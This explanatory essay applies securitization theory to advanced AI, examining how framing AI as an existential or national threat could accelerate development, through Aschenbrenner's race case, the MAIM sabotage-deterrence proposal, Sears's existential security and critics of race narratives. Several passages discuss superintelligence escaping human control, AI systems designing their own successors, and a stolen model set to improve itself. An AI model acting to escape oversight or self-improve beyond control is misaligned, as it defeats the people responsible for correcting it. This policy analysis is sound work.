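# How framing AI as an existential threat can accelerate its development

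## What securitization means and how a warning could speed up AI

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Scholars of international relations developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how governments win support for emergency powers. Some have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) because warnings about AI have become common. Many researchers and the heads of some leading AI companies say that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and many politicians say that a hostile state could get it first.

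A warning that a technology may kill everyone can lead other people to build more of it, and sooner, even though the person giving the warning presumably wants less of it, or at least wants it later. A listener who believes the warning may conclude that the right people need to control such a powerful technology soon.

### Security as a speech act

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use language to do things as well as to describe them. A bride who says "I do" marries by saying it. Philosophers call this kind of utterance a speech act, and promises and declarations of war are other examples. Austin also separated what a speaker does in saying something from what the speaker brings about by saying it. A man who shouts to skaters that the ice is thin has warned them however they respond, but he does not control whether they turn back or hurry to get across before it breaks.

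Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, applied the idea to security. During the 1980s many scholars wanted the study of security to cover poverty, migration and the environment as well as armies. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver (1995) rejected two assumptions that these reformers shared with the traditionalists they opposed: that security problems exist before anyone talks about them, and that more security is always better. Wæver argued that "the utterance itself is the act", because an official who calls a development a matter of security moves it into a special area and claims a right to use whatever means will block it.

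Speech acts can fail, as a promise fails when nobody believes the person who makes it. Wæver's main example is Eastern Europe, where communist governments for decades treated almost any unwelcome change as a threat to the system's survival. That gave them grounds to suppress it, with tanks as a last resort. In 1989 the appeal to survival stopped working. The leaders' own circle had lost faith in it, and nobody wanted to be the one to call the country to order.

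### The parts of a threat claim

Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde set out the full theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Other scholars call the group the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute to which Buzan and Wæver belonged. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the theory has four main parts besides the speech act. A securitizing actor, usually someone with power or standing, declares that something's existence is threatened. The referent object is the thing that needs protection, which may be a state, a religious community, an industry or an ecosystem. The audience is the people who must accept the claim. If they do, they legitimize extraordinary measures that they would not accept in normal politics, such as secrecy, emergency spending or a ban.

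A speech by the French president François Hollande, analyzed in E-IR's textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory*, illustrates the parts of securitization. After gunmen and bombers attacked Paris on November 13, 2015, Hollande declared that "France is at war" with an army of jihadists that had attacked the country because it was a country of liberty. The referent object was therefore a way of life as well as a territory. He called the destruction of the Islamic State group a necessity, which left no room for waiting, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. The audience accepted this. Over the following months, France stepped up its air strikes in Syria, and its security forces used new and controversial powers at home.

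If the French had refused, Hollande would have made only what theorists call a securitizing move, an attempt that has not succeeded. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver that emphasizes an "intersubjective understanding", a belief shared by members of a political community. The audience may be the whole public, a legislature, or a small circle of military or business leaders. A researcher who tells a parliamentary committee that AI may end human life has made a securitizing move, but the issue stays in ordinary politics until people who can grant emergency powers or money agree.

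That researcher probably lacks the standing to do more. The E-IR chapter distinguishes securitizing actors from "functional actors", such as journalists, academics and think tanks, who influence how a threat is presented but cannot move an issue out of normal politics themselves. Most scientists who warn about AI are in this second group, so other people decide how to respond to the danger they describe, possibly for reasons of their own.

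This argument assumes that people construct threats, which is easier to see by comparing two cases. Suppose a country builds a coal power plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten people a year on the other side. Nobody expects the neighbor to bomb the plant. If the same country fires a missile over the border and kills five people, bombing the launch site becomes a serious option, even though the smoke kills twice as many people every year. The responses differ because people treat missiles as a matter of national survival but leave smoke to diplomats and lawyers.

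An obvious reply is that somebody meant to fire the missile and may fire another. This is a good reply, and Wæver's account is consistent with it. Wæver describes security as a field in which each side tries to force its will on the other, and repeats Buzan's observation that environmental threats are generally unintentional. A threat is easier to construct when there is an enemy behind it. A rival government plainly has a will, but people who doubt that AI is dangerous often doubt that a machine could have one. A speaker who warns about a rival government therefore starts with an advantage over one who warns about AI itself.

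Both speakers benefit from their audience's inexperience. People can judge everyday AI for themselves, but until recently they could only hear about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies securitization theory to AGI and argues that people with direct experience can weigh it against the story of a threat, while people without it put up little resistance to the story.

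A threat that securitization theorists call "constructed" can still be real. Those who study how France securitized the Islamic State group accept that the group existed and killed people. Similarly, one can examine how a warning about AI affects its listeners without deciding whether the warning is true.

### From nations to humanity

Speakers who agree that AI is an existential threat may disagree about the referent object, meaning whose existence is at stake. National framing presents AI as a threat to a nation, usually because a rival state may get it first. Humanity framing presents AI itself as a threat to all people, which calls for joint restraint.

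The Copenhagen School had trouble at first with claims as large as the second. Wæver held in 1995 that the concept of security refers to the state, and that security in non-state terms had no literature or tradition of its own. The 1998 book admitted other referent objects, but it still said most securitization would take place in the middle range of world politics, among states and similar groups. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, recall that such groups easily cast each other as threats, while a speaker who appeals on behalf of the whole world has difficulty finding an audience. They then ask whether they had overlooked something above the level of states, and introduce the term macrosecuritization for threat claims on that larger scale, whose referent object may be the West, socialism or humankind. In their terms, humanity framing attempts a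 macrosecuritization of humanity.

Their point about audiences applies fairly strongly to AI. A president can address a nation and a legislature can approve funding, but humanity has no shared government that can do the same. Framing AI as a threat to humanity requires several powerful governments to accept that framing, and each must believe the others have too, since restraint by one alone may look like surrender.

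The political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) nevertheless proposed a security policy centered on humanity's survival, and later studied why great powers so often fail to respond to threats on that scale. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, admire the attempt but doubt that the logic of national security can be applied unchanged to the whole planet. They fear that the habits of national security would carry over, and that a few powerful states would end up speaking for humanity.

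### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

A securitizing move is a request to set aside ordinary politics because people may not survive otherwise. In ordinary politics, people argue about a problem, legislators weigh it against other uses of money, and the losing side can try again the next year. Many alarming statements about AI are not securitizing moves because they don't include such a request.

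Risk framing, also called riskification, presents AI as a source of possible harm to be managed by standing rules, not as an enemy to defeat. Hobson and Corry distinguish threats from risks by their causes. A threat implies a direct chain of events that ends in harm, while a risk concerns the conditions that make future harm possible. For example, a government that fears an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon may treat the danger as a risk and require developers to test every new system before release, indefinitely. If it treats the danger as a threat, it may ban such systems overnight or secretly take over the laboratories. Later returning the issue to ordinary legislation and debate is called desecuritization. Wæver generally preferred desecuritization, which he summed up as "less security, more politics!"

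### What counts as acceleration

Acceleration means that AI capabilities arrive earlier, or with more resources behind them, than they would have without the warning. Suppose a capability arrives on date *T* after a warning and would have arrived on date *T′* without it. The warning then accelerated the capability by *T′* − *T*, and a negative result means the warning slowed it down. The same comparison works for the money, computer chips or researchers at work on a given date.

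Nobody observes *T′*, so rapid progress after a warning does not show that the warning caused it. Cheaper chips and ordinary commercial hope might have produced the same progress. A warning may also have sped up AI even if progress is slow, because progress might have been slower still without it. Movement of staff between laboratories can also be mistaken for acceleration. Suppose a warning persuades ten engineers to leave one laboratory and found another. If they would have done the same work had they stayed, the date has not moved. It moves if the new laboratory attracts money that would otherwise have gone into something like property, or if competition makes both laboratories work faster.

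A single warning can also both speed up and slow down AI development, for example by encouraging an investor and frightening a legislature into passing a licensing law. Acceleration is then the net effect, which may differ between countries. A government that funds its own laboratories and blocks chip sales to a rival speeds up its own AI development and slows down the rival's. Calling an effect acceleration does not imply that it is good or bad. Someone who thinks careful developers should lead may be glad that their warning sped those developers up.

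### Three routes from a warning to acceleration

**A warning about AI can motivate people to found or fund AI companies.** The argument is roughly that advanced AI is dangerous, somebody will build it regardless, and the danger depends on who builds it and how carefully, so careful people should build it before careless people do. A warning supplies only the first premise. The argument gives no reason to start a company to people who think that governments could stop the technology, or that good intentions would make little difference to how it behaves. But a convincing warning gives people who already accept the other premises a motive to build AI or, if they are rich, to fund it.

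A warning can recruit people to AI development without achieving securitization in the full sense. A dozen people with access to money may be enough, even if the public never accepts emergency powers. A warning can therefore fail as a securitizing move, leading to neither a ban nor a treaty, and still accelerate AI.

**The warning turns a rival's lead into the threat.** A government accepts that AI is enormously powerful and dangerous, but changes the referent object (what must be protected) from humanity to the nation. It then fears that a foreign rival will control AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces this language in the United States, from Vice President JD Vance's 2025 speech in Paris about "hostile foreign adversaries" to the policy submissions of AI companies. It argues that such language turns choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national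 survival. A safety rule that delays development by six months then looks like it helps the enemy.

Part of the danger is what political scientists call a security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself, others cannot tell whether it plans to attack, and they arm too, which leaves everyone less safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear this outcome between the United States and China. They note that in 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which would mean that Americans accepted the idea of a race before they had a serious competitor.

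Rivalry fits the Copenhagen School's theory most closely of the three routes, because its audience is officials and legislators and its extraordinary measures are emergency spending or suspended rules. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) treats narratives of existential risk from AI as securitizing moves that mobilize attention, authority and resources for regulation. But a government can direct that attention and authority to a national laboratory as easily as to a regulator.

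**A warning about AI's dangers also advertises its power.** The claim that AI could take over the world implies that it could do extraordinary things, and a listener can accept the second idea while rejecting the first. Rendall and colleagues write that superintelligence may be "as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice". They mean this as a warning, but the same line could appear in a pitch to investors. They recognize the military form of this problem, noting that an arms race could start because whoever builds superintelligence first might dominate the world. But the promise of power can also appeal to investors who aren't thinking about rival states.

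A warning about AI can promote the technology only by convincing people that it is more powerful than they thought. This effect should therefore be strongest while few people outside the field expect much of AI, and should fade once anyone can try the systems. A good demonstration probably persuades an investor faster than a prediction of doom does.

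## The case for treating advanced AI as a security threat

Some writers want governments to treat advanced AI as a matter of survival. They think ordinary politics is too slow for a technology that could upset the military balance within a few years or escape human control. Those who frame AI as a threat to the nation want their country to stay ahead of its rivals, or at least be able to stop them, while those who frame it as a threat to humanity want countries to show restraint together.

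### Winning a lead and spending it on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who later founded an AI investment firm, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon anyone has built. Once AI systems can do scientific research, a country could run billions of them at once and make decades of military progress in a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but its opponents' technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Even nuclear weapons might not protect a country that fell behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms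 of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

Aschenbrenner expects China to compete for this advantage. American companies were well ahead when the essay appeared, but he thought the Chinese government had not yet grasped what AI could become and might outbuild the United States once it did. The largest computing clusters need enormous amounts of electricity, and in the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. China could also steal American AI technology. Aschenbrenner describes security at the American laboratories as hardly better than at any start-up, and estimates that their unpublished methods would be worth at least as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, would be worse, because if the stolen system could do AI research, the thief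 could immediately set it to work on improving itself.

Aschenbrenner also takes the danger from AI itself seriously. He calls controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem, but he expects researchers to solve it if they have time. A lead over rival countries would provide that time. If safety researchers needed a six-month pause, a country two years ahead of its rival could pause and still be 18 months ahead, while a country two months ahead would fall four months behind and so probably wouldn't pause. Aschenbrenner therefore treats staying ahead as a condition of safety and considers a close race the most dangerous situation.

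A treaty could in principle give both countries time, but Aschenbrenner calls hopes for one "fanciful". A government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand what it could gain by cheating. He thinks arms control was stable in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. Under an agreement not to build superintelligence, one secret program might give a country a decisive advantage. He would therefore wait to negotiate until the United States had clearly won. It could then offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits, and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, if they gave up their own projects. His model is the bargain behind nuclear nonproliferation, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they agreed not to build nuclear weapons.

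Aschenbrenner argues that private companies can't manage any of this, because only a state can vet staff thoroughly, imprison people who leak secrets, and guard data centers against a foreign intelligence service. He also objects to chief executives commanding what would amount to an army. He expects a government project by 2027 or 2028, probably a joint venture in which the state works with the laboratories much as the Pentagon works with Boeing. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also calls it the only sane option. He admits that he isn't confident a government would run it competently.

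The argument depends on the leading country giving up some of its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner himself complains that no laboratory has shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety. He can reply that this is a reason to merge them, since a company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors and a single national project would have none at home. But the project would still have a foreign rival, and officials would have to guess how far behind it was. Because each side would be hiding its work, they might not know whether their lead was two years or two months. They would also have spent years hearing that a few months could decide the fate of the free world, which would make it harder to choose to wait. Some critics go further and charge that such arguments create the race they describe.

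### Deterrence by sabotage

Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that countries will have a strong incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival gains a permanent lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds its plan around this incentive. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

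Hendrycks and his co-authors agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could determine who holds power, but they don't believe other states would let one country build it unopposed. A country that kept control of its superintelligence could dominate the others, and one that lost control might endanger everyone, including its allies. Either outcome would threaten other states, so they would have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side launches nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate.

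A state would sabotage a rival's AI project in steps. It would begin by spying and might then interfere covertly, for example by bribing an insider to corrupt the training data. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's power or cooling, and as a last resort it could bomb the building. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that AI projects are vulnerable because the most advanced ones need data centers too large and hot to bury easily. The best chips also come through a fragile supply chain, and most laboratories guard their secrets poorly.

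The threat of sabotage could slow AI down. Suppose a country plans to let AI systems design their own successors with hardly any human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an intelligence recursion, and regard it as the most plausible route to dominance and a plausible way to lose control of AI. If a rival announces that it will sabotage any project that attempts this, the first country might choose a slower method that keeps people involved. It might instead go ahead and fortify its data centers, but this would leave less money for research and look to the rival like proof of bad intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that states would eventually prefer inspections to endless spying and sabotage. Sabotage would then be the penalty for breaking an agreement, which answers Aschenbrenner's worry that a country that cheated could win everything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise concludes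 that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, though it is unlikely to halt progress for good.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organization, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter. They argue that a country loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the plan would be useful even against a determined country, because it would use up the country's resources and reveal its intentions. This is plausible, but it changes the proposal from deterrence, which works without an attack, to delay, which requires states to attack each other's data centers, perhaps repeatedly, and some of these states have nuclear weapons.

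David Abecassis, another critic, argues that AI systems might go from improving themselves to superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years, and that states could agree on earlier limits once they could inspect each other's projects. Neither side can know yet who is right. If Abecassis is, a state that waits for clear evidence will act too late, and a nervous state may attack on poor evidence.

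The plan also needs AI projects to stay somewhat vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants data centers as well protected as the most secure military bases. Someone who accepts that superintelligence would decide who holds power still has to choose between these policies, and that choice largely determines whether the national security case speeds AI up or slows it down.

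### Humanity as the thing to protect

Sears proposed a policy for humanity's survival, "existential security", to address threats that people create and that could cause the collapse of civilization or, at worst, human extinction. States and global institutions would carry it out, planning over generations. Countries would protect humanity mainly through mutual restraint, such as agreeing not to train AI systems beyond a certain level, and resilience, such as keeping vaccine factories ready or being able to restore a power grid quickly. Resilience would help against a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, but probably much less against a superintelligence that nobody controls, so protection from AI would depend mostly on restraint.

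Sears considered the existing approaches to security inadequate for such dangers. Human security concerns the safety of individual people from threats such as hunger, disease and violence. A government could make progress on all of these and do nothing about a small chance that everyone dies. National security relies mainly on military force and a balance of power, and Sears warned that this approach could make threats to humanity worse. If a country beats its rival to an AI system it can't control, its own citizens are still at risk from that system.

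Sears and Aschenbrenner both want an international agreement in the end, but Aschenbrenner wants one country to win first. The difference depends heavily on how likely the builder of a superintelligence is to keep control of it. Let *p* be that chance, *W* the value of winning and *L* the loss if the system escapes control. Ignoring what other countries do, a secret program is worth the risk only if *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. A government that thinks control is nearly certain will be tempted to cheat on any treaty, but one that thinks loss of control is likely, and would destroy it along with everyone else, has little to gain from cheating. Fear that a rival will cheat doesn't change this much, because building an uncontrollable system first would be no protection against a rival's. Sears's approach therefore becomes more practical, and Aschenbrenner's less attractive, as governments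 become more convinced that AI itself is dangerous.

Governments might agree on restraint more easily for AI than for climate change. Climate policy affects almost everyone who drives a car or heats a home, whereas limits on the most advanced AI would at first bind only the few companies and governments that can afford to build it. Climate change also unfolds over decades, and slowing it means rebuilding whole economies. A ban on training more powerful systems would be simple by comparison. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science, but the heads of several leading AI companies have signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They would find it awkward to deny the danger now, though they can still oppose limits by presenting themselves as the right people to handle it.

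Limits on advanced AI are easier to enforce while few companies can build it, but that advantage may not last. Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by about a factor of three every year. At that rate, a system that only the richest companies can train today would need about one-hundredth of the computing power in four years. Governments would then have to watch many more people to enforce the same limit.

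### Who would act for humanity

Hobson and Corry fear that pursuing security on behalf of humanity can lead to worldwide surveillance. They see a sign of this in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers such surveillance as a way to prevent anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilization.

The history of the word "humanity" also troubles Hobson and Corry. Powerful people have called others savages, denying that they fully belonged to humanity, and have committed violence in its name. Hobson and Corry add that treating everyone as one endangered species hides inequality, since some people create far more of the danger than others and some are far more exposed to it. They also fear that "a global security elite" would decide what threatens humanity and what to do about it.

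The nuclear nonproliferation regime gives some support to this objection. Aschenbrenner admires it and says that American military power backs it. The regime lets a few countries keep bombs that the rest have promised never to build. A similar regime for AI could let one or two countries keep the most powerful systems and justify this as protecting humanity.

A defender of Sears can reply that his proposal for mutual restraint would mainly bind powerful countries, because they have the dangerous technology. If nobody acts on behalf of humanity, a small elite will still make the decisions. A few company executives and officials already do, and Aschenbrenner's plan would give those decisions to a largely secret national project. Governments could also give smaller countries a vote on the limits and inspect only large data centers. Such narrow inspections would work only as long as dangerous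 AI needs large data centers. If people could one day build it on ordinary computers, defenders of existential security would have to choose between the surveillance that Hobson and Corry fear and the risk that somebody builds it. The objection is therefore stronger against permanent and universal controls than against limits on a handful of laboratories.

### National measures that protect other countries

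Governments may not have to choose between protecting their own citizens and protecting everyone. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyzed 25 American documents and statements by government agencies, technical organizations and news outlets, labeling passages by theme and counting how often each theme appeared. Most of the technical groups presented AI as a danger to humanity. Government bodies varied in emphasis. In a 2019 report by a national security commission, about 11 percent of the labels concerned military uses and 3 percent concerned regulation, compared with about 2 percent and 20 percent in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. These counts do not show which policies made anyone safer.

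Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use examples to argue that one country's security measures can protect others. A government that fears terrorists will use AI to develop a biological weapon may require AI companies to limit what their systems can do in biology, and tighten the screening of orders for DNA sequences that someone could misuse. The government adopts these rules to protect its own people, but they also make other countries safer because epidemics spread across borders. This can happen even when the motive is rivalry. If the United States makes its companies secure their model weights so that China can't copy them, the same protections keep out terrorists and criminals.

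Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also think national action can help bring about international action. A government already has agencies, budgets and a public that expects protection, so it can start sooner than a group of governments that must first negotiate. The two note that states gave up biological weapons programs for national reasons before they negotiated a treaty.

They accept that the two aims can conflict. A government that worries mainly about defeating a rival is likely to use AI for military purposes, spend more on developing it and take less care. In an extreme case, it might bomb the rival's data centers. They conclude that what governments choose to protect matters less than how they describe the threat and which measures they adopt.

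One way to tell helpful measures from harmful ones is to ask whether a government would want its rival to copy them. The United States would be safer if China also screened DNA orders, and probably if China also kept model weights away from terrorists. It would feel less safe if China copied a crash program to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's advice to build the largest computing clusters in the United States as fast as possible fails this test, but much of his advice about securing model weights passes, even though he wants to secure them to beat China.

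## The argument that security framing starts the race it warns of

Some critics think that Aschenbrenner's advice would create the danger he wants to prevent. If American officials believe that China may build superintelligence first, they will hurry. Chinese officials will notice and hurry too, starting a race that was not already under way. The fullest version of this argument draws on Sears, who asked why governments so rarely act together against dangers that threaten everyone.

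### Why warnings on behalf of humanity fail

Sears wrote about a pattern he called macrosecuritization failure in a doctoral dissertation that he finished shortly before he died in 2023. In this pattern, someone with a reasonable claim to be heard describes a danger as a threat to all of humanity and proposes extraordinary action that could avert it, but states do too little to remove or reduce the danger.

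There is no world government, so the great powers decide whether to act on such a warning. Sears proposed elsewhere that a great power is a state able to threaten humanity's existence. He assessed the harm eight leading states could do through nuclear war, climate change and AI, and found that only China, Russia and the United States qualified. In his theory, a warning succeeds when the great powers agree that the danger is real and that it matters more than their rivalry.

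Humanity framing and national framing compete within each government because they usually lead to opposite policies. Suppose a treaty would stop every country from training AI systems beyond a certain size. Officials who fear AI itself will think the treaty makes their country safer, even though it halts their own best laboratory, but those who fear a rival will think it trades an advantage for a promise the rival may break. Sears found that national framing usually wins, and that great powers then neglect the common danger because "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

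He named three conditions that influence which framing wins: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence domestic groups with a stake in the outcome have over the state, and what political leaders believe about the threat. The balance of power matters because a government that sees a rival catching up will be reluctant to accept limits on itself. China's rise makes that balance less stable, so by this reasoning AI has arrived at a bad time for humanity framing.

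Matthew Rendall builds on Sears but emphasizes timing. In a summary of his 2026 article *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in*, he argues that people disagree about whether a dangerous technology threatens humanity while it is new, and by the time they agree, institutions have grown up around it and it is hard to give up. His example is nuclear weapons, and he thinks AI may follow the same course. People also put off dealing with a danger that is unlikely to strike in any one year. In surveys, many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, but most didn't name it among their country's biggest problems. Leaders may therefore neglect a threat to humanity even if nobody tells them to fear a rival more.

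### A forecast that could make itself true

Gideon Futerman, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied Sears's theory to *Situational Awareness* soon after the essay appeared. Aschenbrenner presents a government project to build superintelligence mainly as a forecast, but Futerman treats it as a speech act. He argues that telling officials their nation's survival depends on superintelligence and that a state project is coming makes the project more likely, and that people who might have opposed it may see no point in trying.

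Futerman counted words in Aschenbrenner's essay to show what Aschenbrenner wants readers to fear. "National security" appears 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of the seven uses of "existential", three refer to an "existential race" with China, and only one clearly refers to the risk that AI poses to humanity.

These counts show fairly well where Aschenbrenner puts his emphasis, and they fit his plainest statements, such as "the United States must win", but they don't show much else. "National security" is also the ordinary name for a branch of government, so anyone who wants the state to run AI development will use the phrase often. A writer can also describe people losing control of AI without using the word "humanity", and Aschenbrenner treats that danger as serious and unsolved. The counts also can't show how the essay affected its readers, which is what Futerman's charge is about. Evidence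 for that would have to come from officials or investors who changed their plans after reading it.

Futerman argues that a government that thinks it must lead in AI to survive will race even if it has no real competitor. He cites the Manhattan Project, which continued after the German bomb program had failed, and the "missile gap" that Americans feared during the Cold War. If he is right, a country that treated AI as a matter of survival to get ahead would have to stop treating it that way before it could use its lead to work on safety.

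Futerman also thinks that framing AI as a matter of national survival would bring superintelligence sooner by persuading governments to fund it. Aschenbrenner himself expects the largest AI systems to become enormously expensive. If only a state could afford them, and would pay only to ensure its survival, then a government that never saw AI as a matter of survival would never start the project. Holding back would also be easier than people assume, since governments would only be giving up a huge expense. This argument looks weaker now than in 2024, because private investors have since committed sums on that scale. President Trump, for example, presented the $500 billion Stargate project to build computing capacity for OpenAI as a private investment.

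Futerman's complaint about how Aschenbrenner treats a pause in AI development is stronger. He points out that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a few words as clearly not the way forward, then relies on that dismissal to conclude that the nation must race. Aschenbrenner also uses the danger to the nation to explain why a pause is impossible, so each claim supports the other and neither has much independent support. Aschenbrenner does argue separately that countries would cheat on a treaty, but that objection applies to only one way of pausing.

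Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a rival that sees itself losing has strong reasons to go to war before the race ends. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would make people more likely to lose control of the technology and would undermine liberal democracy in the winning country. To avoid their conclusion, a supporter of racing has to say that the advantage would be less than decisive, which removes much of the reason to race.

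The same reasoning makes Futerman somewhat hopeful. If any state's attempt to win would provoke the others, every state has an interest in nobody trying. They might also find it easier to agree before anyone has superintelligence, because no country would have to give up a weapon it already had. He notes that the Cold War often kept smaller regional rivalries in check, and suggests that a shared fear of AI could do the same to the rivalry between the United States and China. The precedent is imperfect because the superpowers restrained their allies out of fear of each other, while Futerman accepts that his proposal needs a danger that both sides fear.

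### Whether failure is true by definition

Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure includes an inadequate response by states. Futerman originally wrote that if national framing leads to such failure, the framing is "definitionally" dangerous. A reader objected that nobody can prove a fact about the world by definition. If "failure" just means that states did too little, saying that failure leaves people in danger adds no information.

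Futerman conceded that he had worded the point badly but defended the underlying claim. By definition, failure is bad, but a critic can still dispute whether national framing causes failure by examining particular cases. He also called the definition slippery, because he could imagine an appeal to humanity failing while governments still dealt with the danger effectively. National rules on DNA orders, which also protect other countries, would be an example.

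This reply answers the logical objection, but the argument now depends entirely on the historical record. Sears looked at ten attempts to present something as a threat to humanity, from atomic energy in the 1940s to the loss of biodiversity, and several succeeded at least in part. To test his theory fairly, a researcher would have to use what leaders said before they decided to judge how they framed a danger, and what states did later to judge the result. Inferring national framing from the fact that a government built the weapon would make the argument circular again.

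Even a careful test might find that rivalry causes both the national framing and the failure to cooperate, since governments that already distrust each other will probably do both. Changing the language alone would then achieve little. Sears's theory partly allows for this, because the balance of power is one of its conditions. It implies that wording matters most when the other conditions are finely balanced, not that better wording will always produce a treaty.

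### Talk of a race before the race

If framing has effects of its own, talk of a race should sometimes come before the race itself. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered this possibility early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, when companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had just announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. They assessed the dangers of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. They were concerned that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that the risk of conflict would grow. Talk alone can have these effects because a laboratory that believes it is behind may skip a test even if it is wrong.

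By 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh had concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this judgment, largely agree with it. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they say much of the lobbying for an AI race comes from the technology industry. This lobbying reminds them of earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

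Scholars disagree about whether the United States and China are already in an arms race over AI. The finance scholar David Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, describes them as in a full one, and cites China's state-backed data centers and American limits on chip exports. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened those limits, for example by allowing the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed its survival was at stake would be unlikely to do that. Heavy spending on AI also fits ordinary commercial competition. There is better evidence that the story of a race is widespread than that the two governments are acting on it, although outside observers would see much the same evidence if China had a secret program.

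The story of an AI race could still become true through a security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. Contributors to a 2026 essay collection from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, including the historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono, reached a similar view. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they think race talk is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

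### Planning for a state takeover

A prediction can also come true because people merely expect others to act on it. Anton Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025) examines forecasts that the state will soon take charge of advanced AI. Leicht uses "securitization" more narrowly than the Copenhagen School does, to mean that decisions about AI move from companies and civilian officials to the military and intelligence agencies.

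Several groups gain from predicting a takeover. Start-ups would struggle to displace an established AI company with close ties to the government, especially if the state demanded expensive security measures. Companies that sell AI to the military can impress investors with the prospect of lasting contracts. Leicht points out that Alexandr Wang's Scale AI had recently won such a contract when Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Advocates of AI safety may hope that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product will accept strict controls on a strategic weapon. Others may predict a takeover simply because it is a vivid way to say that AI will be important.

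Other people then plan around the prediction. A research group that hears from every leading laboratory that a state takeover is coming will rewrite its proposals in the language of security so that officials will read them. Donors fund that work, and people in the field stop asking whether the state should take over and start asking how. None of them has to think a takeover is wise, or even fear China. Leicht jokes that people will hurry to rename the safety institute, and Britain had just renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

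Leicht admits that the forecasters may be right, whatever their incentives, and that a shock from abroad could bring the security agencies in quickly. But Leicht sees commercial and political barriers to a takeover, and saw little sign in early 2025 that one had begun. Leicht would prefer to keep the question open, because secrecy would shut out independent experts and the public and would be very hard to reverse. Leicht also warns that a takeover could start conflicts over access to AI, damage competition among American laboratories and cause safety to be neglected in a military race.

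The worry about competition may not always speed up AI development. Private investors pay for most American AI because they expect to profit from it, and they might invest less if the government controlled the results. A forecast of state control could therefore slow AI development if it came true.

### Accepting more danger in order to win

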